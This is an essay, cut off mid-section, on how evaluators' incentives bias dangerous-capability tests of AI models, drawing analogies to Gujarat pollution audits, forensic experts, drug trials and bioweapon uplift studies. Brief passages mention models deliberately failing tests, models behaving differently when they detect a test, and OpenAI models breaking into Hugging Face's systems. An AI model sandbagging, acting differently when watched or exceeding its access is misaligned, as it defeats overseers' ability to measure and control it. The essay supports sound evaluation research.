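# Incentive biases of dangerous-capability evaluators and how to check their calibration

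## What a dangerous-capability finding claims and how it can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The abilities that get the most attention are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and automating the research that produces better AI. Evaluators cannot safely test most of these directly, so they use proxy tasks, which require the same skills. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can do them, someone has to act, for instance by holding back the release.

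Some of these tests take days and others take weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models since late 2023, describes the range in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Question sets are among the quickest, and a second AI model grades the answers against an expert's marking guide. In agent tasks, the model works through a long job by itself, such as finding a hidden string of text inside a target computer. In red-teaming, people deliberately probe the model for harmful abilities or failures. Uplift studies are the slowest. They compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, to measure how much better people do with the model (the uplift). AISI advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

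### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

The companies that build the models test them first. Government institutes also test some of them, including AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A third-party evaluator is neither the model's developer nor a government body; a prominent example is METR, a nonprofit in California. Until recently, third-party evaluators mostly queried models from their own offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a newer arrangement, the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to that of an employee. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

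The result usually informs a decision about a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance by a company or a law, that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" may not be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", the safeguards are required earlier, during development. An internal committee reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision, so the company decides whether a model that it built and hopes to sell is safe enough to release.

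Thresholds of this sort began as voluntary policy and have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's safety policy by the British research centre GovAI. In the EU, market access can now depend on a finding. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) notes that since August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself and, if necessary, restrict their availability. The paper also describes how quickly a government can act on a single report. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. Anthropic said a reported way around the models' safeguards had prompted the order. The government lifted it on 30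 June, with conditions, after CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them strong.

A dangerous-capability finding may mean only that a developer cannot rule the capability out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. Astra had done well enough in early tests that OpenAI could no longer rule out either ability, but the company did not claim that Astra had either. It treated this uncertainty as reason enough to tighten security and to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard.

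### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

OpenAI's careful wording reflects an asymmetry in the evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that when a model completes a task, we know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, either the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found how to bring it out. A better prompt, a new tool or a little more training might later turn the failure into a success. Nobody has a principled method for telling when a test has reached the best a model can do, so the score is a lower bound on ability.

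Elicitation means drawing out that best performance. Evaluators reword prompts, allow more attempts and computing time, bypass safeguards, or train the model further on the kind of task being tested. Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Riegler and colleagues cite a set of 89 tasks on which one unchanged model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the harness. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what a test drew out of it.

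How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is a human attacker, evaluators don't need to find the model's limit. They only need to be better than the attacker at bringing out its dangerous capabilities. They can have a head start, because a company can give them a version with no safety training and let them train it further. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they think current evaluations fall well short of it, and the head start disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the worry is a model acting on its own, evaluators have no attacker to measure themselves against, and the model might fail tests on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that behavioural tests can't put an upper bound on what a model can do unless the model cooperates. That cooperation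 is already in some doubt. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about an international scientific review, reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit.

Scores can also be too high. Barnett and Thiergart call a success conclusive, but that holds only if the success was real. Grading models make mistakes, and AISI warns of overestimates when evaluators tune their setup on the same tasks they later test on. A model may also pass the proxy tasks even though the real attack is much harder, because the proxies leave out most of what goes wrong in practice.

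In a hypothetical example, a company has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can do at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Model A can do 60 at its best, but the evaluators give it a bare prompt, one attempt at each task and no tools. It does 40, so they wrongly clear it. Model B can do only 40 at its best, but its evaluators wrongly flag it because their automatic scorer counts 55 tasks as solved. The scorer accepts shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file left on the test machine. Anyone who reads only the scores will think B is more dangerous than A, when A is the more dangerous model.

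More testing of the same kind would not correct these errors. If the 100 tasks are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error on a score of 40% (the typical size of the error from chance alone) is about 5 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks it falls to about 1.5. But Model A's score would still be close to 40%, so the larger test would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. Model A has to be retested with a better harness, and someone has to read the transcripts of Model B's 55 passes and remove the 15 that were not real.

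### Where a lean can enter

Both sets of evaluators may have made honest mistakes. An incentive bias is a more specific kind of error, in which findings tend to be too high or too low because of what the evaluator stands to gain or lose. It can affect which test the evaluator chooses, how much effort they put into it, and what they report.

The choice of test covers the tasks, the pass mark and the scoring rule, so Model B's lenient scorer falls under it. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so an evaluator can get a high or low score by choosing the area. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That seems a fair description of a young science, but the lack of detail also leaves the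 company free to choose the deciding test after it has seen early results.

Bias toward a low score can enter most easily through effort, because an evaluator who wants one only has to stop early and doesn't have to fake anything. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Haste could explain this lapse as well as motive could, and the same entry extends the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Outside testers are often in a worse position. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification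 Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers limit what evaluators may see and demand results on very short timelines.

Promises of effort are also hard to hold anyone to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which commits the company to further training, better prompts and whichever tools bring out the most capability. The reviewers gave it fairly good marks but wanted specifics, such as how much computing power the training would use.

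Selective reporting can make a finding misleading even when every published number is true. Suppose that Model A's evaluators had also tried a good harness, seen 58%, and published only the 40%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on private information. Selection can push a score up as well. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for AI tests in which the published figure is always a company's best score so far, to imitate real reporting habits. With noisy measurements, that figure rises over time even when the model has not changed. A list of every setup the evaluators tried would expose either kind of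 selection. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without details of elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about one testing configuration.

### What each evaluator stands to gain

The incentive to be lenient is the better documented of the two. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest inside companies, which compete on speed and market position while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest, because companies choose and pay many of them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies before 2008, which banks could drop for a more generous rival. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, makes the same point about evaluators who need steady demand from the companies they test. Evaluators can face pressure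 even when companies don't pay them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), draws on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry for computing power or access to models and feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger it. A government institute that relies on companies for early access can face the same pressure.

Writers on AI auditing have given less thought to incentives to overstate danger. Kalkar and colleagues mention political and ideological conflicts of interest but leave how to gauge them to further research. The incentives to overstate danger in the table below are inferences from each evaluator's position.

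| Evaluator | Pull towards finding more danger | Pull towards finding less danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful to customers and investors | A finding above the threshold delays release and adds costs |
| Government institute | Serious findings help to justify its budget and powers | It relies on companies for early access to models |
| Third-party evaluator | Alarming results attract attention, and funding from donors who worry about AI | It relies on companies for contracts and access |

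Every row lists a pull in each direction, so a critic can find a motive for any result. An incentive is a reason to check a finding, but it does not show that the finding is false. A sceptic could read OpenAI's announcement about Astra as advertising. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The expense of these delays counts against the sceptic's reading. It does not prove the finding, though, because the company gave a second reason for slowing down, which was that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in an incident that did not involve Astra. Determining whether Astra could do what the threshold describes requires examining the tests.

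### Two meanings of calibration

A measurement is calibrated if its errors don't consistently go in one direction. A calibrated kitchen scale reads slightly high on some days and slightly low on others, and the errors cancel out over many weighings. Evaluators are calibrated in this sense if their scores, across many models, are not consistently above or below what the models can do. One wrong verdict is not enough to show a bias. Because weak elicitation lowers scores, these tests probably tend to underestimate capabilities even when no one's interests influence the results.

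Calibration in this sense is compatible with caution. The company in the invented example might apply its safeguards at 40% instead of 50% because it judges that missing a dangerous model would do more harm than a false alarm. That changes how the company uses the score, and it doesn't distort the measurement as long as the evaluators don't adjust the score itself.

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur. Checking this with a measure such as the Brier score requires many numerical forecasts and their outcomes. Many capability findings are not numerical forecasts. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra gives no probability and is compatible with anything later testers find.

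## An experiment on who pays the auditor, run with factories in Gujarat

Finding out whether evaluators lean in one direction requires many of their findings and a trustworthy second measurement of the same things. Both are hard to get for AI models, but four economists got both for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also changed who paid the auditors to see whether the reports would become more accurate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports this two-year experiment, which the economists ran with the state's environmental regulator.

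### Audits that factories bought

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential. Each factory chose its auditor and paid for the audit. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. If the report was bad, the regulator could fine the factory or shut it down.

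The rules included safeguards against dishonest auditors. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed new certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480) for an audit, while a real audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

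### The reform

The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, whatever they reported. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of a real audit and left a small profit.
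- Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the factory, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers averaged the differences between each auditor's readings and the repeat readings, across six water and three air pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

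Late in the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there did not know their readings might be checked, and the results affected neither their pay nor anything the regulator did. These measurements show how auditors reported when they thought nobody would check.

### What the repeat measurements revealed

The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the fine solids in smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The second team found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

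The second team's readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' did. Without that comparison, the auditors' cluster would not have proved much. Factories might have cut their pollution just enough to pass, since cutting further costs money, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most factories could just meet. In either case, the second team would have found the same cluster. The second team also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some auditors may have made clean factories look dirtier than they were, because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

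One pair of readings could differ for innocent reasons, because a factory's emissions change from day to day. Over the 566 pairs from factories under the old system, those differences should roughly cancel, but auditors still reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The second team found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors reported about 85%, so roughly 29% of readings were false reports of compliance.

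Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the average understatement shrank by nearly 70%. But the auditors were still not fully honest. For particulates, they placed 39% of factories in the band just below the limit, while the second team found 14% there.

The whole change does not seem to come from better auditors signing up for the new system, because the same firms reported differently under each system. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system. Judged against the repeat measurements, their readings improved by 0.15 standard deviations under the new system, but that estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 0.10.

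### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and most of the drop was in water pollution. Part of this difference came from a few very high readings at factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because the same factories had records of violations and were far above average on other pollutants.

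The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest factories, which risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported accurately. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with under 10% for factories less than 50% over the limit. More accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

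### Why nobody knows which part worked

Each factory in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. When the accuracy pay began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. That suggests the accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed between the two years. The evidence for the repeat visits is weaker. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the second team had recently rechecked one of their factories.

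The parts of the reform may also depend on each other. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee instead of spending it on measurements. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. Copying only one part, such as the central pool, might not reproduce Gujarat's results.

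Gujarat kept most of the package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, reports that in 2015 the state introduced software that assigns auditors at random statewide. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the experiment, lists a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors among the new rules, but not the accuracy bonus. Two years of data are too few to show whether the gains last, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who do the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

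### Experts who have to use judgement

Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up their numbers. An AI evaluator can go wrong in subtler ways, because testing a model involves many judgement calls. An experiment on expert witnesses is closer to that situation. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to rate how dangerous certain offenders were. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but the researchers had hired all of them and given them the same files.

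The Association for Psychological Science's press release *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes a two-day training workshop, followed weeks later by a meeting with a real attorney and four offenders' files to score. The experts used two standard risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution-side expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence-side experts did. Not every expert showed the bias, and the researchers believed that most people in the field try to be objective.

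Later work is less clear. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports an experiment in which 159 psychologists and psychology students judged whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. Each participant was told that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. The overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants on the defence side emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those on the victim's side did. A structured method, in which participants compared each piece of evidence with several explanations in a grid, made no significant difference. The participants knew they were in a study and received a voucher for a few euros, so they had less at stake than Murrie's experts. The study also had fewer participants than planned, which makes a small effect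 on the ratings easy to miss. Even so, the result is a reason to check which evidence an evaluator stresses as well as the verdict.

Otzipka and Volbert also point out that Murrie's experts diverged more on the less standardised of the two scales, which fits the idea that bias grows when scorers have more room for judgement. If the same holds for AI, red-teaming reports should be more vulnerable to bias than question sets with a fixed marking guide.

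Changing who pays would not remove every bias, because experts also choose their work. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death-penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and none would take them only from the prosecution. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.0, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for any side. Similarly, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take jobs testing it for danger, and they would be the same people if they were paid from a central pool.

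### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has the most data on what happens when a company pays for a test of its own product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pooled papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

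The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor might also choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, which a checklist about randomisation and blinding would not catch. Similarly, an AI evaluation could be well run but test the wrong tasks.

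These studies were not experiments on funding, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the work in Gujarat. Companies may mainly fund trials that they already have good reason to expect will succeed. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for favourable results and low for conclusions. The pattern has persisted, however. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

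### How far the comparison with AI holds

Repeating a smoke measurement works because the regulator, the factory and both teams agree on what the instrument should read, but there is no agreed reading for the most an AI model can do. If a second team tested Model A from the earlier example with the same bare prompt, it would get about 40 again, not the 60 the model can reach. Repeating the test would expose invented scores and might catch grading mistakes if the second team were careful, but it would reproduce any error from weak elicitation.

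A second team could try harder instead, but a higher score would still be only a lower bound on the model's capability, and a matching score might mean that both teams had missed the same way of eliciting it. Matching readings in Gujarat were good evidence that the auditor had told the truth, but matching scores are much weaker evidence that an AI model is safe.

AI models should be easier to recheck than factory chimneys in one respect. A company can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team, whereas a factory's smoke can change in the ten days between two visits. But the company has to agree to share the copy, and the factories in Gujarat could not refuse the second team.

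Sample size is another problem. The cluster below the limit was visible because auditors had filed hundreds of readings against the same legal limit. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and each sets its own thresholds, some in words instead of numbers. A suspicious pattern in so few results would be very hard to tell from chance.

Random assignment also requires auditors who can do each other's work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same work. Among dangerous-capability evaluators, a team that specialises in biology can't easily replace one that specialises in hacking. Duflo and colleagues expect that assignments longer than a year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

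The researchers also had the advantage of knowing the likely direction of the bias in advance, because factories wanted low readings. AI evaluators can have reasons to lean either way, so the direction of their bias isn't known beforehand.

The payment problem remains, and if anything, auditors whose work is harder to check have more room to please whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay AI auditors, as well as disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to think such changes can help, but its 80% drop in false reports can't be used to predict the effect in AI, where nobody could yet count the false reports.

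### A simulated evaluator that sells its services

A simulated market can get around the missing second measurement because the program sets every model's true abilities. Dave and colleagues built one to study evaluator capture, the risk that an evaluator becomes less useful to everyone else because its income depends on the companies it tests. In their simulation, six AI companies compete for customers over 40 rounds. In the capture version, the evaluator charges a fee for each submission, and a company can submit several times per round and keep its best score. Companies that pay also get an early indication of how new tests will weight different skills.

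Publishing only the best score inflates the result more as the number of tries grows. The simulation's write-up approximates the expected best of N tries as μ + σ√(2 ln N), where μ is the true score and σ is the typical size of the random error. This overstates the effect when N is small. For ten tries it gives 2.1σ, while the exact figure for normally distributed errors is about 1.5σ. If σ is 5 percentage points, as with a random set of 100 tasks, the best of ten tries would on average be almost 8 points too high. Dave and colleagues cite a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4.

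The researchers ran one version of the simulation in which AI language models made the companies' choices and another in which simple fixed rules did. With language models, the gap between published scores and what users got out of the products widened by about 0.01 on average, but that average comes from only two pairs of runs. Market concentration, which measures how far a few companies dominate, rose under the fixed rules, in 30 pairs of runs, and fell with the language models. Neither change in concentration was large enough, given the number of runs, to rule out chance.

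The simulation can show how a payment scheme might distort scores. Its two versions disagree, which is a warning that the wider effects may depend on how companies respond. But the simulation can't show that real evaluators are biased, or by how much. The paper sets the size of the early-access advantage so that the effect stands out from random variation, and it presents the results as hypotheses to test on real markets.

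The simulation also leaves out the tests that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The simulated companies always want high scores. A company trying to stay below a capability threshold would want low ones, and it could run ten noisy tests and report only the lowest score. By the same arithmetic, the model would then look almost 8 points less capable than it is.

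## Biological-weapons trials and the case for preregistration

A company can report only its lowest score because nobody outside knows which result it had planned to report. The usual remedy in medicine is preregistration, in which researchers write down the outcomes they will measure, their analysis and the decision that will follow before they know any results, and deposit the plan somewhere that records the date. Four public studies of whether chatbots could help people towards a biological weapon are a good test of what preregistration adds, because they asked similar questions with very different amounts of planning.

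*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described an exercise for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which teams of researchers played attackers. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 model helped biologists and students find dangerous information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which beginners worked with low-risk materials in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial.

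| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Three groups of three or four non-scientists, for one hour | None | All groups obtained information that the researchers found alarming |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three, over seven weeks | Four teams with internet only | Plans scored 0.22 points lower with a chatbot, on a 9-point scale |
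| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, for up to five hours | Half of each group, with internet only | Accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 for students, on a 10-point scale |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, over eight weeks | 76 novices with internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, and 6.6% without |

The three older studies tested chatbots from 2023, so their results no longer describe what AI can do. Their designs are still worth studying because each study's conclusion went further than its data.

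### The missing comparison group

In the MIT exercise, each group had an hour and one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4. The participants tried to find out how somebody might cause a pandemic, then reported what they had learned. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses.

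Participants did no laboratory work. Every group used a chatbot, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise can't separate what the chatbots added from what an hour of searching would have turned up. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the work was a qualitative classroom exercise they had not preregistered, and that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

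Two of the five authors were affiliated with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. One of them, Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the study, was also affiliated with SecureDNA, a foundation that develops screening for synthetic DNA orders. The paper urged AI companies to let outside specialists evaluate new models, and it called for universal screening of DNA orders. An alarming result strengthened the case for these organisations' work. The two may well have joined them because they already believed in the danger, and nothing suggests that the authors misreported what the students found. But leaving out a comparison group makes a chatbot look more dangerous than it is, a bias that favoured their interests.

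RAND's study did include a comparison group without chatbots. For each of four attack scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on a written plan. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores. Every plan had serious flaws. Across the 12 main teams, the combined score averaged 3.30 for plans written with a chatbot and 3.52 for plans written without one.

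RAND's incentives are less clear. It paid for the study from donations and its own income, but it depended on AI companies for secure access to their models. Its president had published a newspaper article in August 2023 on how to regulate powerful AI, so a critic might have expected RAND to find danger. It didn't, so the result is harder to dismiss as the one RAND wanted.

### Too small to reassure

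A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could detect a difference of about one point on the nine-point scale, and that detecting 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times as large. If chatbots had improved plans by half a point, the study would probably have missed it. The researchers acknowledged that their results could not disprove a risk, yet they also listed as a key finding that planning a biological attack was beyond what chatbots could assist with. The low scores support part of that claim, since no team reached a workable plan, but they don't show that the chatbots made no difference.

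The results of small studies also depend on whom they count. Partway through, RAND noticed that its teams were struggling to get useful answers and added a team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the highest of the 15. RAND had good reasons to leave it out of the main comparison. The team started late, only four experts scored its plan, and the plan skipped a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The team's success also seems to have come from reading scientific papers, not from the chatbot. But if RAND had added this team to the eight main chatbot teams, their average would have been 3.52, the same as the internet-only teams. If it had also added two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots, the average would have been 3.18. A rule written beforehand would have settled which of these figures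 to report.

OpenAI's study was larger, with 25 people in each of its four groups. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, designed the tasks and the marking guide and graded the answers. It had also supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges in RAND's study, so the two studies were not fully independent. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4. The experts got a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which a company that only wanted a reassuring answer would have had little reason to provide. The students got the ordinary version and lost time trying to get around its safeguards.

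Participants with GPT-4 gave more accurate and more complete answers on average, but OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It described the effect on accuracy as "at most a mild uplift". It also acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects, so the results give weak support for the words "at most".

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out another way in which both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their results: they tested planning and finding information, but not making a weapon. Walsh also warned that a perceived conflict of interest will remain when companies fund studies of their own models. OpenAI had much to gain from a reassuring headline at the time. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* relayed a suggestion in the press that the company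 was trying to reassure policymakers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

The difference in total accuracy was "not statistically significant" under the Bonferroni correction, a stricter standard that OpenAI used because it had tested many things. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When there is no real effect, a single comparison therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, and ten independent comparisons have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten must reach significance at 0.5%. This lowers the chance of any false positive to just under 5%.

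A stricter significance level makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose a chatbot truly raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations, and a study compares 25 people who have it with 25 who don't. If the study tests only for an increase, it has about a 79% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level and about a 43% chance at the 0.5% level. OpenAI's study had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the level to 0.1% and the chance of detection to about 23%.

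In a drug trial, the correction restrains the company by guarding against false positives, which make a useless drug look effective. In a test for danger, the same correction favors the developer, who benefits when a real effect is missed. OpenAI noted in its write-up that common statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, although a false negative may do far more harm in safety testing.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. In his view, it belongs in studies that test many possibilities without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI's study had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single test of that hypothesis would have given a significant result. Marcus guessed that the mistake was not deliberate.

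Some of his other evidence is weaker. Marcus compared the GPT-4 group's better results on all five tasks to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent like coin tosses. If chance had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have done better on every task. Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

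The correction is defensible because OpenAI's write-up mentions no plan naming total accuracy as the main outcome. Someone who had seen the data could have argued for completeness instead, or for the experts alone, or for a single task. If a critic can choose the outcome after seeing which one passes, the 5% level no longer limits false positives to 5%. Dividing that level by the number of comparisons guards against this, whoever chooses the outcome. But the correction is stricter than necessary when the measures are correlated, as accuracy and completeness probably are.

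Marcus was probably right about the main question, but the footnote does not prove that OpenAI chose that question before seeing the data. If OpenAI had named total accuracy in a dated plan, it could have run one test at the 5% level with no correction. Marcus called for much the same thing, a single preregistered test with a larger group of experts. Even then, a significant result would only have meant that the effect was unlikely to be zero. OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how much extra accuracy would be dangerous.

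### What the 2026 trial fixed in advance

Hong and colleagues recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. In 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025, the participants worked without teachers on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

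The team registered that outcome and the type of test before the participants started. It had also calculated the sample size in advance. An independent statistician assigned participants to the two groups using public random numbers drawn at times the team had registered beforehand. The staff who assessed the samples and analysed the data did not know who had used AI.

Several things changed after the registration:

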